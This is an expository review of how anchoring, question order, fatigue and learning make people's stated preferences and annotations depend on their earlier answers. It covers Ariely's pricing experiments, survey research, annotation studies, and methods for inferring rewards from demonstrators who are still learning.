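The best-known experiments on reference levels are in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average shop price of about $70. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. A random device decided which answer would count towards a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer carefully.

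Students whose digits were above the median stated prices 57% to 107% higher than the rest. For the keyboard, the fifth of the class with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the vast majority valued a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

The correlations between digits and prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. In a sample of 55, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.55, so the experiment leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

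Five further experiments used unpleasant experiences, which have no market price for people to recall. In one, 132 students listened to a 30-second scream over headphones. One group then said whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, another group said whether they would for 50 cents, and a control group got no such question. All the students then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear sounds of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times each. Each time, the computer drew a random price, and students heard the sound and earned that price only if it exceeded the one they had named, so they did best by stating their true minimum.

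The group that started from 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, the group that started from 10 cents asked for 40, and the control group asked for 44. The gap did not close over nine rounds, although everyone knew exactly what the sound was like. But within each group, people asked for more money for longer sounds, and the ratios between their prices for different durations were the same whatever the anchor.

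Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that anchors only weakly affected the prices people put on common goods. Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 and found a smaller effect than the original had. The 2003 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much an anchor will change the price someone puts on a familiar good.

### The first answer as an anchor for the rest

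An outside number is not necessary. Ariely and colleagues also ran a version with 90 students, longer sounds and higher pay, in which half the students priced the sounds from shortest to longest and half from longest to shortest:

| Order | First price | Second price | Third price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | 100 seconds: $3.78 | 300 seconds: $5.56 | 600 seconds: $7.15 |
| Longest first | 600 seconds: $5.16 | 300 seconds: $3.65 | 100 seconds: $2.01 |

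The students had little idea what to ask for the first sound, so the two groups' first prices were fairly close, even though one group's sound was six times as long as the other's. The students then priced the middle sound by adjusting from their own first price, so the group that had started with the shorter sound asked for $5.56 and the other group asked for $3.65.

The order also changes how much duration seems to matter. Using only the first price each person gave, the longest sound is priced at 1.4 times the shortest. The ratio is 1.9 within the group that started with the shortest sound and 2.6 within the other group. The data don't show which ratio is right. People who price one sound alone may give too little weight to its length, while people who price several in a row may feel obliged to make the prices differ.

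A smaller experiment with 44 students tested whether recent anchors override old ones. The students priced three different but equally unpleasant sounds, and before pricing each one they answered a question about a specific payment. Half saw payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents, and the others saw them in reverse order, so everyone had seen the same three numbers by the time they priced the last sound. For that sound, students who had started at 90 cents and had just seen 10 asked for 63 cents, while those who had started at 10 and had just seen 90 asked for 45. The first number had more influence than the latest, even though it had come with a different sound.

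This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people treat the numbers as information about the sounds, because the order of the information should then make no difference.

At the end of the 90-student experiment, participants ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the ranking did not depend on the anchor. The anchor also had no clear effect at the end of the 44-student experiment, when 72% of one group and 64% of the other chose the sound over a finger in a vise. But each group had only about 22 people, so the standard error of the difference is 14 percentage points, and the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

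Anchoring can affect choices as well as prices. Another 59 people chose between drinking a mixture of Gatorade and vinegar and listening to the unpleasant sound, with no money involved. Those whose first question mentioned one minute of sound were willing to endure an average of 82 seconds to avoid the drink. The average was 162 seconds, about twice as long, for those whose first question mentioned three minutes.

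### Orderly answers at the wrong level

Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern by proposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Suppose someone would find anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an ordinary wine and anything from $10 to $50 for a rare one. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges, so the person might or might not agree to buy the ordinary bottle at that price. Once they have said "yes", the rare bottle must be worth more than $25 as well. The later answers are orderly because the person derives them from the first.

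Someone who remembers all their earlier choices and avoids contradicting them will pass the usual tests of rationality even if the first choice was arbitrary. Those tests therefore can't distinguish a stable preference from a remembered answer.

Comparing two halves of a session does not reveal anchoring, because both halves contain the same anchor. Suppose a person's prices scatter by 10% around a level set by their first question. The average of ten such answers has a standard error of about 3%, so the averages from two halves of a twenty-question session will typically differ by 4% or 5%. If a different first question would have raised the level by 50%, as in the noise experiment, that difference is only about a tenth of the error. A program fitted to the first half will also predict the second half very well, despite the error.

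The ratios between prices show how the person values a long sound relative to a short one, but the anchor affects the weight they give to noise relative to money. That weight is usually the one that matters, because most decisions trade one feature against another.

Agreement between people can be just as misleading. Ariely and colleagues had 53 students bid against each other, in groups of six to eight, for payment to hear the sounds. Everyone in a group had the same anchor, either 10 cents or a dollar, and saw all the bids. In seven of the eight groups the bids moved closer together over nine rounds, but the prices in groups with different anchors did not converge. The average payment per sound was 59 cents in the high-anchor groups and 8 cents in the low-anchor ones. Someone who saw only one group could have watched its bids converge without learning that the price depended on the anchor.

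### A first price and a follow-up

Economists ran into the same problem in contingent valuation, which uses surveys to estimate what people would pay for things that have no market price, such as a cleaner lake. The answer to one yes-or-no question about a price gives little information about a respondent's value. Many surveys therefore add a second question, with a higher price after a "yes" and a lower one after a "no". If a respondent bases both answers on the same value v, the answers narrow v to an interval.

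In a simple model of starting-point bias, the respondent's value moves part of the way towards the first price b before they answer the second question:

v₂ = (1 − γ)v + γb

If the first price is $50, a respondent with v = $30 and γ = 0.4 says "no", and their value moves to $38. They then accept a follow-up price of $35, and the analyst concludes that they would pay between $35 and $50. If the first price is instead $20, they say "yes", their value falls to $26, and they turn down $28. The analyst concludes that they would pay between $20 and $28. Neither interval contains the respondent's original value of $30, and the two intervals do not overlap.

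The respondent never contradicts themselves in this model, since v₂ always lies on the same side of b as v. The bias is visible only across many respondents, where the values implied by the follow-up answers shift towards the first price and vary less than the values behind the first answers.

Herriges and Shogren (1996), in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, propose starting-point bias as one explanation for why first and follow-up answers imply significantly different distributions of value, a discrepancy several earlier authors had noticed. They use simulations to show how this bias could distort estimates, and they apply their model to a survey in north-central Iowa. *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* drops the assumption that one value produces both answers. It finds that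 the two values are highly correlated but not identical, and that treating them as identical can severely distort the estimate.

The discrepancy could also have causes other than anchoring. Respondents may believe that the first price is the project's actual cost, then suspect that the price is negotiable when they see a second one. They would then answer the second question strategically, even though the lake is worth the same to them as before. A wrong assumption about how values are distributed in the population can also look like starting-point bias. The discrepancy is good evidence against conditional independence, but it doesn't identify the cause.

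### Order effects in repeated choices

Choice surveys ask each respondent to choose repeatedly between options that differ in several features, including price. This is close to what a preference-learning program does. Day, Bateman and colleagues (2012), in *Ordering effects and choice set awareness in repeat-response stated preference studies*, ran a large choice survey about improvements to tap water. They varied the order of the choices systematically and looked for two types of order effect. A position-dependent effect comes from how many questions the person has already answered, and a precedent-dependent effect comes from what those questions contained.

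They found robust evidence of order effects. Some respondents saw all the choices in advance, which should reduce the effects if they arise because people do not know what is coming. Advance notice changed the pattern of the effects but did not remove them.

Like tiredness on a known schedule, a position effect that is the same for everyone leaves the likelihood a product. So does a precedent effect that depends only on the earlier questions. A common example would be a person who judges each price as a good or a bad deal compared with the price in the first question:

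log odds of buying = β × (value − price) + g × (first price − price)

The program knows the first price, so it could include a term for the comparison with that price. If it leaves the term out, it will overestimate how much the person cares about money, because the coefficient on price will be β + g instead of β. If the person instead compares each price with those they accepted earlier, each answer depends on earlier answers, so the probability of all the answers is no longer the product of the probabilities computed for each question separately.

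Questions asked before the first choice can also influence answers. *Distal order effects in stated preference surveys* reports an online survey on climate policy in which the order of earlier attitude questions substantially changed respondents' opinions on features of the policies, and with them the amount they were willing to pay. Researchers add practice questions because early answers tend to be noisier, but *Learning how to choose* points out that a practice question may itself anchor later answers.

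### Sequence effects in annotation

Annotators label or rate long series of items to produce data for training and testing software. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether their answers depend on the previous one, using the model

yₜ = w₀ + w₁yₜ₋₁ + w₂gₜ + noise

where gₜ is an expert's answer for the same item, or the average of many workers where no expert answers existed. If annotators judge each item on its own, w₁ should be zero. For true-or-false labels they used the same terms to predict the log odds of "true".

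The sign of w₁ depended on the task. When workers judged which of two events happened first, w₁ was −0.57 among those who agreed with the experts at least 60% of the time. For an item otherwise equally likely to get either label, this means a 36% chance of "true" after a "true" and a 50% chance after a "false". When workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, w₁ was −0.17, which means a 46% chance of "true" after a "true". Negative values are consistent with both a contrast effect and the gambler's fallacy, in which someone who has just answered "true" feels that a "false" is due.

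In ratings of machine translations on a 100-point scale, w₁ was instead positive, at 0.03 for reliable workers and 0.19 for those who had failed the quality checks. If w₁ is taken as the correlation between neighbouring ratings, a hundred ratings are equivalent to about 94 independent ones from the reliable workers and 68 from the others. Among the reliable workers, w₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they were still learning to use the scale at first.

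A small w₁ does not prove that earlier items have little influence. Good items mostly get high ratings, so w₁ combines the pull of the previous rating with any contrast to the previous item, and the two can cancel. Suppose the pull is λ = 0.15, the contrast is κ = 0.2, and differences between items account for 60% of the variance in ratings. The regression would then give w₁ = 0.15 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.03, the same as for the reliable workers. Adding the expert's answer for the previous item to the regression would separate the two effects.

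Even the small coefficient left a visible bias, because all the workers saw the translations in the same order. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-rated translation than after a low-rated one. Averaging over 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues expect little effect on rankings of whole translation systems, because their outputs appear in random positions, but the scores of individual translations remain biased.

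Fixed orders also make it hard to tell what causes an order effect. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed labels that 908 people gave to 3,000 tweets in batches of 50. The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive". Earlier tweets might have changed the annotators' standards, or the annotators might have been tired or bored, which Beck and colleagues consider plausible. Every annotator of a batch saw its tweets in the same order, so these explanations cannot be distinguished using the data.

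In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the following texts lower subjectivity scores than they otherwise might have. This is only one person's impression, but if it is accurate, the scores were affected by contrast with several earlier texts, and a model that includes only the previous item would capture only part of that effect.

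### People who judge the outputs of language models

People's ratings and comparisons also help train and rank language models, but there is little direct evidence on anchoring or order effects in this work, including how large they are. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists primacy and recency effects among the biases that probably affect these raters, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lists anchoring.

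*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) directly tested whether people judge each answer against the last one they saw, and found no such contrast effect in the short term. It used votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. A contrast effect would make voters harsher just after they saw a strong model. Each additional 100 rating points for the better model in a voter's previous comparison was associated with a next verdict 0.11 points less harsh (standard error 0.09), which is compatible with no effect. Comparing only votes under the same identifier gave an estimate of 0.25 points less harsh (standard error 0.09), which is in the opposite direction from a contrast effect.

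The same study finds that verdicts became harsher over the months as the models on the site improved, which would fit a standard that people build up slowly. But the models' average rating rose almost linearly over time, so one cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that changed steadily.

The result also covers only the influence of the previous models' quality, not of the voter's previous vote, so people may still repeat or balance their votes. A plain choice between two answers would also hide most contrast effects. If a brilliant previous answer makes both current answers look worse by the same amount, the difference between them and the probability of choosing either stay the same, but their ratings on a scale would fall.

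Ratings of exchanges with a language model can be very unstable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched the PRISM data set for cases where one person had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator gave an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Anchoring could explain some of this instability, but so could carelessness or noise. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether ratings change with the order of presentation, which would help distinguish anchoring from these other causes.

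People can try to appear consistent only with answers they remember. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice that their stated preferences had been swapped. If people remember their own answers this poorly, the wish to appear consistent may influence them less in long sessions than when they name three prices for the same sound. They could also try to stay consistent with an answer they never gave, if the program displays it as theirs.

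The cleanest test of anchoring would use a random earlier judgment. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) sets up this test for language models that grade answers from 0 to 5, attaching to the answer an earlier score drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. Because this score is unrelated to the answer's quality, any relation between it and the new grade must come from the attached information. A separate condition mentions only that the answer is a revision, since the word "revision" alone might change the grade. The same design would work with human raters.

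## Practice, fatigue and changes in the person's state

People also change during a session for reasons unrelated to any particular earlier answer. They get used to the questions, get tired, or come to see the task differently. If a program assumes that behaviour stays the same throughout, the size of the resulting error depends on what has changed.

### Noise, rule and weights

Suppose a customer's reward falls by 0.2 for each minute a delivery takes and by 0.1 for each bedroom window the robot passes, so the customer would accept up to half a minute of delay to avoid passing one window. The quiet route takes five minutes longer and passes 18 fewer windows. With β = 1, the log odds of "quiet" are 18 × 0.1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0.8, and the customer says "quiet" 69% of the time.

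Tiredness may simply make the answers noisier. If β drops to 0.5, the log odds fall to 0.4. The answers depend only on β multiplied by the weights, so this drop looks the same as halving both weights. Practice raises β as the customer gets better at comparing routes.

A tired customer may also save effort by changing the rule, for example by looking only at the delivery time. Windows then stop affecting the answers, although the customer may care about quiet as much as before. The weights themselves may also change, for example if a neighbour's complaint makes the customer care twice as much about windows.

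| Customer | Apparent weight of a minute | Apparent weight of a window | Delay accepted per window | Share of "quiet" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 minutes | 69% |
| Tired, β halved | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.5 minutes | 60% |
| Looks only at time | 0.20 | 0 | none | 27% |
| Cares twice as much about windows | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 minute | 93% |

A robot that always takes the route with the highest reward would behave the same if it halved every weight, because the ranking of routes depends only on the ratios between weights. Extra noise therefore has little effect on the robot's choice of route, though it makes the ratios slower to learn. A changed rule or a shift in weights alters the ratios, and therefore the robot's choice of route.

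Asking one question many times cannot reveal which change took place. A customer who says "quiet" 60% of the time could be tired, or attentive and giving each window a weight of 0.078. To tell these apart, the program needs questions that vary minutes and windows separately. Occasional neglect is even harder to recognise. A customer who ignores windows in half of the answers says "quiet" 48% of the time, about as often as one who considers everything but cares half as much about windows.

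Any of these changes acts as a hidden state if it comes at a different point for each person and the program cannot observe it.

### How a fixed order distorts the weights

A change in noise can distort the ratios between the weights if the program asks about one feature early and another late. Suppose the first ten questions offer routes that differ only by five minutes, and the last ten offer routes that differ only by ten windows. Each difference is worth one unit of reward, so an alert customer picks the better route 73% of the time in both halves. If the customer tires and β drops to 0.5 after the tenth question, they pick the better route only 62% of the time in the second half. A program that assumes β = 1 throughout will on average estimate the weight of a minute correctly at 0.2, but will estimate the weight of a window at 0.05, half its true value. Practice would produce the opposite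 error, making the feature in the early questions look less important relative to the later one.

Shuffling the questions corrects the ratio between the two weights. Each feature then gets a similar mix of alert and tired answers, and the customer picks the better route about 68% of the time for both. The program underestimates both weights by a quarter, so it still estimates that one window is worth half a minute.

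Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, found a distortion of this kind in rankings. In one of their experiments, 302 Stockholm bus commuters ranked nine versions of the bus service. The usual analysis breaks such a ranking into a series of choices (the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on) and treats them as independent. People took less care over the bottom of the list, where β was about a quarter of its value for the first choice. Having to change buses mattered about as much as a 20% shorter journey when the analysis used a single β for all ranks, but 2.3 times as much when each rank had its own β.

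Researchers cannot randomize the order of choices within a ranking, because the respondent's preferences determine which options remain for the later choices. Noise differed between ranks, but separate weights for each rank fitted the data significantly better than separate values of β alone, so people may also have used different criteria for good and bad options.

### Fatigue in a series of train choices

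Bradley and Daly also looked for fatigue in a Dutch survey on train travel. Each of 234 people repeatedly chose between two train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of transfers and comfort. The services came from a set of nine, and the questions continued until the software could infer the person's full ranking, which took about 13 answers on average.

The first question had an obvious right answer, so Bradley and Daly set β to 1 for the second answer and estimated it for the others relative to that. The estimates were between 0.7 and 0.8 for most answers from the fifth to the ninth, about 0.36 for the twelfth and thirteenth, and 0.24 from the fifteenth on. When the options are nearly equal in reward, the information an answer gives about the weights is proportional to β², so the twelfth answer would give about an eighth as much as the second.

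However, the estimated value of travel time hardly changed. It was 11.60 guilders an hour with a single β, and 11.56 or 11.24 with the two versions that let β change. Bradley and Daly point out that the ratios may have been protected because each person received the pairs in a different random order. They advised against asking more than about ten such questions in one experiment, and suggested that analysts who randomise the order can probably do without a separate β for each question.

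To check that their method had not created the decline, they simulated answers with constant noise to the same questions, and found no decline. But all the simulated people had the same weights, so differences in taste may still explain some of the apparent fatigue. Nine options make 36 pairs, so software that needed only 13 answers must have skipped pairs whose outcome it could infer. The pairs left for the end would tend to be close neighbours in the person's ranking, where the person is nearly indifferent. Weights averaged over 234 people may predict a clear preference for such a pair, and the model would then count the person's near-random answers as noise.

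### Longer surveys without a decline

Bradley and Daly's 1994 journal article on fatigue became the standard reference for keeping surveys short. Daly later co-wrote *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012), which argues that the article has too much influence for a result from a single data set. *Not bored yet* reanalyses five travel surveys, in which each person answered up to 8, 15 or 16 questions in random order, and estimates β for each position in the series. The table gives β for the last question relative to the first in seven of the paper's nine samples.

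| Sample | People | Questions each | β for the last question | Clearly different from 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, first sample | 1,563 | 8 | 1.00 | no |
| Atlanta toll road, second sample | 1,146 | 8 | 1.17 | yes |
| Atlanta toll road, third sample | 1,110 | 8 | 1.23 | yes |
| Rail time, cost and safety | 397 | 15 | 1.61 | no |
| Danish commuters | 472 | up to 8 | 1.21 | no |
| Danish non-commuters | 1,725 | up to 8 | 0.61 | yes |
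| Sydney commuters | 237 | 16 | 1.34 | no |

Only the Danish non-commuters gave noisier answers at the end than at the start, and Hess and colleagues trace this to the first question. So many people chose the option on the left that travel time had no statistically significant effect on their first choice. This habit is easy to predict, so the first answers look reliable. By the second question β had fallen to 0.35, and it then partly recovered. In the remaining two samples, from Sydney and another Australian city, β did not steadily decline either.

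Hess and colleagues suggest that the train survey may have bored people by repeatedly showing them the same nine options. They found no obvious link between their own results and the type of survey, so this remains a guess.

They also tested whether the weights changed, by fitting a separate model to each position in the series. In eight of the nine samples, this fitted significantly better than letting only β change. The test is only approximate, because it ignores that the same people answered all the questions. Most of the movement in the weights looked random, but there were some trends. In the third Atlanta sample, people became more sensitive to both tolls and travel time as they went on, beyond the change in β.

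Letting β vary made almost no difference to the estimated value of travel time. For the Danish non-commuters, it fell from 33.6 to 32.7 kroner an hour. This is expected because all five surveys randomised the order of the questions, and it may not hold for surveys that ask everyone the same questions in the same order. Sixteen questions is also far fewer than a professional rater answers in a day.

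### Practice and fatigue in different people

Earlier studies differ on whether answers become more or less reliable as a survey goes on. Hess and colleagues review one in which respondents improved over the first nine questions and then got worse, and another that found more noise in the second half of a twelve-question survey. In a third, the most reliable answers came at question 16, the last one. Survey length alone evidently doesn't determine whether answers get worse.

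Fatigue may depend on how people take a survey. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, surveyed people by post and online about high-speed internet service. People who answered by post were consistent throughout, while the quality of the online answers declined. Online respondents might click through the questions in one sitting while people with a paper form take breaks, but the two groups could also have differed from the start.

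A single β for each question shows only the net effect of practice and fatigue. If half the respondents go from β = 0.7 to 1.3 and the other half from 1.3 to 0.7, the average is 1 at both the start and the end, though everyone has changed. A model that gives everyone the same weights also has to treat differences in taste as noise. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014), in *Learning and Fatigue Effects Revisited*, argue that this helps explain the conflicting results. The size of the order effects they found depended on whether their model allowed for unobserved differences between people in weights and noise. In an earlier version of the paper, which used a survey about the management of Polish forests, they add that this dependence is especially strong when the analysis includes too few questions per person.

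In the Atlanta data, the results depended on this choice of model. When Hess and colleagues gave everyone the same weights, changes in β significantly improved the fit for the second and third samples but not for the first. When they let weights differ between people, the fit improved significantly only for the first sample.

Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, let the pattern of change differ between people. Respondents made a long series of choices about protecting rare fish in an Irish lake catchment. The researchers divided the series into early, middle and late phases, then estimated what share of respondents kept the same weights and the same β in all three, and what share changed one or the other in the early phase, the late phase or both. About two-thirds kept both the same. The rest split roughly equally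 between changed weights and changed noise, and most of them showed signs of both early learning and late fatigue.

The model gives only a probability that a person belongs to each group, so a program that learns preferences must treat membership in the unstable third as a hidden state. That state would affect all of a person's early or late answers together, reducing the effective number of independent answers.

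Campbell and colleagues divide early learning into learning how the survey works and learning what one wants. As people come to understand the questions better, their answers become less noisy but reflect the same weights. Someone who had never thought about rare fish, however, may be forming the weights while answering, and then even a perfect model of noise would not make the early answers evidence about the final weights. *Polarization of Tastes* gave each person 144 choices about jobs and has the same problem, because people may make the early choices before they have formed clear preferences. Fatigue may also affect the later choices.

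Practice may also weaken the anchoring effect of the first questions. Hess and colleagues describe a 2008 study by Ian Bateman and others in which people valued a series of unfamiliar goods. Anchoring occurred with the first good, shrank with repetition and eventually disappeared. In the noise experiment of Ariely and colleagues, however, the anchored groups' prices still differed after nine rounds. One possible reason is that the students kept pricing the same sounds and could rely on their earlier prices, whereas Bateman's respondents moved on to new goods.

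### The same moral choices on different days

Changes between sessions are easier to see when researchers ask people the same questions again. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. They repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks, varying only the order of presentation. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, with large differences between individuals. Changes were more common among people who took longer to answer or found the decisions difficult.

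Noise alone could produce a rate like this. Someone who chooses patient A with probability 0.9 every time will give two different answers to the same question 18% of the time. The link with difficulty also fits noisily rational choice, in which answers vary most when the options are close in reward. But a person whose weights change from day to day would also change their answers mainly on close cases, where a small shift in weights is enough to change the choice. A lasting change in weights would be easier to detect, because the answer would switch and not switch back.

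*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one of the kidney questions, in which both patients would gain 25 years of life. One works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years for a kidney, while the other works 30 hours, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. With this many features to weigh, a person might well start out using one rule and end up using another.

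Keswani and colleagues simulated people who, after some number of questions, stopped considering some features to save effort, began considering more, or adopted entirely new preferences. A program using active querying then had to recover from what it had learned before the change. With few features, a Bayesian version soon overtook a program that asked random questions. With many features and a drastic change, active querying did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse. The program had chosen its questions and fitted its model using answers that no longer described the person.

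The Bayesian program kept its advantage when the simulated person had fixed weights and was less reliable on close choices. When the weights varied at random, it kept the advantage only if the variation was small. The simulations can show when active querying would fail, but not how often real people change in these ways.

### Raters who train language models

Companies that train language models often pay people to compare pairs of outputs, and fit a reward model to their choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the probability of each choice so that it depends on the rater's state s, such as how strained the rater is:

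P(A | s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A | s) − R(B | s)]))

The records usually contain no measure of s, so the reward model has to fit the average over all states, each weighted by how common it is:

P(A) = Σₛ P(s) × P(A | s)

If nearly all the judgments come from one state, this is almost the same as the ordinary model. Suppose instead that the judgments come from both rested and strained raters, who compare A, an effusively comforting reply to a worried user, with B, a more practical one. Rested raters choose A with log odds of −0.4, or 40% of the time, and strained raters choose it with log odds of 1.2, or 77% of the time. The reward model will score A higher once more than about 27% of the judgments come from strained raters. If strain only halved β, strained raters would choose A 45% of the time, and B would score higher in any mixture of rested and strained raters.

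Raters who work under the same conditions may be strained at the same time, and comparing their answers would then not reveal the error. In this example, two strained raters agree with each other 64% of the time and two rested raters 52% of the time, so agreement rises as the labels move away from what rested raters would choose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore warn that quality checks based on agreement would not remove a shared bias.

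Strain from distressing material could enter preference data in two ways. People who label harmful content may also rank ordinary outputs for the same contractor and carry the strain from one job to the other, or the ranking work may itself expose them to such material. Most of the public evidence on strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is less direct evidence on preference ranking.

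All this is still an untested hypothesis. To test it, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions, set thresholds for the effect size an initial audit should look for, and propose a pilot study on publicly available models. One proposed sign of rater strain is unusually intense emotional validation in responses, though they have not yet shown that it can be measured reliably. Even a reliable measure would not identify the cause, because well-rested raters may also like being comforted.

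Testing the raters directly would require better records. Preference data sets often include timestamps and sometimes identify the raters, but they usually lack information about workload, breaks and what each rater had seen before. Timestamps alone could show that judgments change over a shift, but not whether tiredness caused the change. The tweet labels that Beck and colleagues analysed don't settle that question either.

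## Demonstrations and corrections that build on earlier ones

People who are new to a task learn from their earlier attempts. A customer who steers the delivery robot by hand may take a street that looks short, get stuck behind parked vans, and choose another street the next day. The second demonstration depends on the first, so conditional independence fails. But the switch also suggests that the customer dislikes delays, and a program that models how the customer learns can use it as evidence.

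### A simulated learner for each candidate

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, replace the stationary demonstrator with one who learns. Two rules describe this learner. One gives the learner's behaviour for any state of knowledge, and the other changes that knowledge after each demonstration. The program keeps a separate simulated learner for every candidate θ, and all of them start with the same knowledge. For each demonstration in turn, the program

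1. works out how each simulated learner would act at this point,
2. multiplies the probability of each θ by the probability that its learner would have acted as the person did,
3. calculates the reward that each θ assigns to what happened in the demonstration,
4. updates each learner's knowledge using that reward.

If the customer cared only about quiet, getting stuck would not have bothered them. The simulated learner for that θ would be no more likely to change streets the next day, so the customer's switch lowers the probability of that θ.

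Write dₜ for demonstration number t, and wₜ(θ) for what a learner with weights θ would know just before giving it. The likelihood is then

P(d₁, …, dₙ | θ) = ∏ₜ P(dₜ | wₜ(θ))

This is the chain rule with each factor still conditioned on the history, but the program only needs the history that occurred, which wₜ(θ) summarises. The program can compute wₜ(θ) from what it has observed, so learning doesn't act as a hidden state here. But someone first has to specify how the person learns.

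Giles and Chan tested the method only on simulated demonstrators, because nobody knows a real person's true reward weights or learning rule. Each simulated demonstrator learns by estimating the total reward that will follow each action in each situation. The estimates start at zero and move towards what the demonstrator experiences, and it uses them to make noisily rational choices.

### What a change of behaviour reveals

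The simplest example has two actions. One yields an apple with probability 1 − ε and otherwise a banana, and the other reverses these probabilities. The demonstrator prefers one of the fruits, and the program observes two attempts and the fruit each one produces.

Unlike a stationary demonstrator, a learner doesn't know the odds at the start, so the first choice is random and gives no information about θ. The second choice is informative because the learner tends to repeat an action that led to the preferred fruit and avoid one that led to the other fruit.

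Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and β = 1. After getting an apple, a learner who likes apples repeats the action with probability 0.73, and one who likes bananas with probability 0.27. If the learner repeats it, the odds are 2.7 to 1 that they like apples. These probabilities don't depend on ε, because the learner reacts to the fruit that appeared, however likely it was. For a stationary demonstrator, the choice of action matters less as ε rises, and not at all at ε = 0.5.

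Giles and Chan measure how much a demonstrator reveals by the mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about θ. With two equally likely candidates, complete certainty would be worth one bit. With the numbers above, two attempts give the following:

| ε | Stationary demonstrator | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.2 | 0.38 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.4 | 0.06 bits | 0.16 bits |
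| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.16 bits |

They also built an environment with four candidate rewards that all lead a stationary demonstrator to behave the same way, so even 500 of its demonstrations gave no information about which reward was true. When the demonstrator was a learner with β = 5, the posterior probability of the true reward approached 1.

In randomly generated environments, a single demonstration from a learner was usually less informative than one from a stationary demonstrator, but a long series from the learner was more informative. Giles and Chan explain that a stationary demonstrator repeatedly shows what the best behaviour is, whereas a learner reacts to many different experiences, including bad ones, and so reveals preferences between outcomes that an expert would never visit.

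Learners are not always more informative than stationary demonstrators. On a five-by-five grid where the demonstrator sometimes slipped sideways, the learner was more informative at β = 2 and the stationary demonstrator at β = 10.

### A wrong model of the demonstrator

Giles and Chan also used the grid to test what happens when the program is wrong about whether the demonstrator is learning. Two squares carried rewards, each with five possible values, so there were 25 candidates, each with a prior probability of 4%. They ran the experiment 150 times with the program taking a learner for a stationary demonstrator, and 150 times with the reverse error. In both cases, the average posterior probability of the true candidate was barely above 4% after 181 demonstrations.

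An average this low could mean that the posterior stayed spread across the candidates, or that it concentrated on a wrong one in nearly every run. The second is more plausible after so many demonstrations, because a misspecified model's posterior usually concentrates on some candidate.

The earliest demonstrations were the most misleading. As a learner gained experience, its behaviour came closer to the program's model of a stationary demonstrator, and individual demonstrations became more useful. This supports the common practice of letting people try a task before recording them. However, the recordings then leave out changes in behaviour that a better model could have used.

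The program's model of how the demonstrator learned did not need to be exact. In one family of learners, a parameter λ between 0 and 1 determines how much the learner relies on the rewards that followed an action rather than on its own estimate of the next situation's value. For a learner with λ = 0.5, the true candidate got a posterior probability of at least 20% when the program used any value from 0 to 0.8. Only the largest mismatches were about as harmful as ignoring the demonstrator's learning altogether.

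But the program always had the right β, the right starting estimates, and the general form of the learning rule. Real people also follow instructions, reason about places they have not visited, and carry over habits from other tasks. The simulations therefore show that the program can tolerate an error in one parameter, but it could do much worse with a fundamentally wrong model of human learning.

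### Weaker and stronger assumptions about learning

In 2019, Alexis Jacq and colleagues proposed a method called learning from a learner, which assumes that later actions are better than earlier ones. Each change in behaviour can then be treated as a comparison in which the person prefers the new behaviour to the old. This requires much less knowledge of how the person learns than simulating them does. But people also try things out of curiosity, and their performance can get worse when they are tired, and the method would count both kinds of change as improvements.

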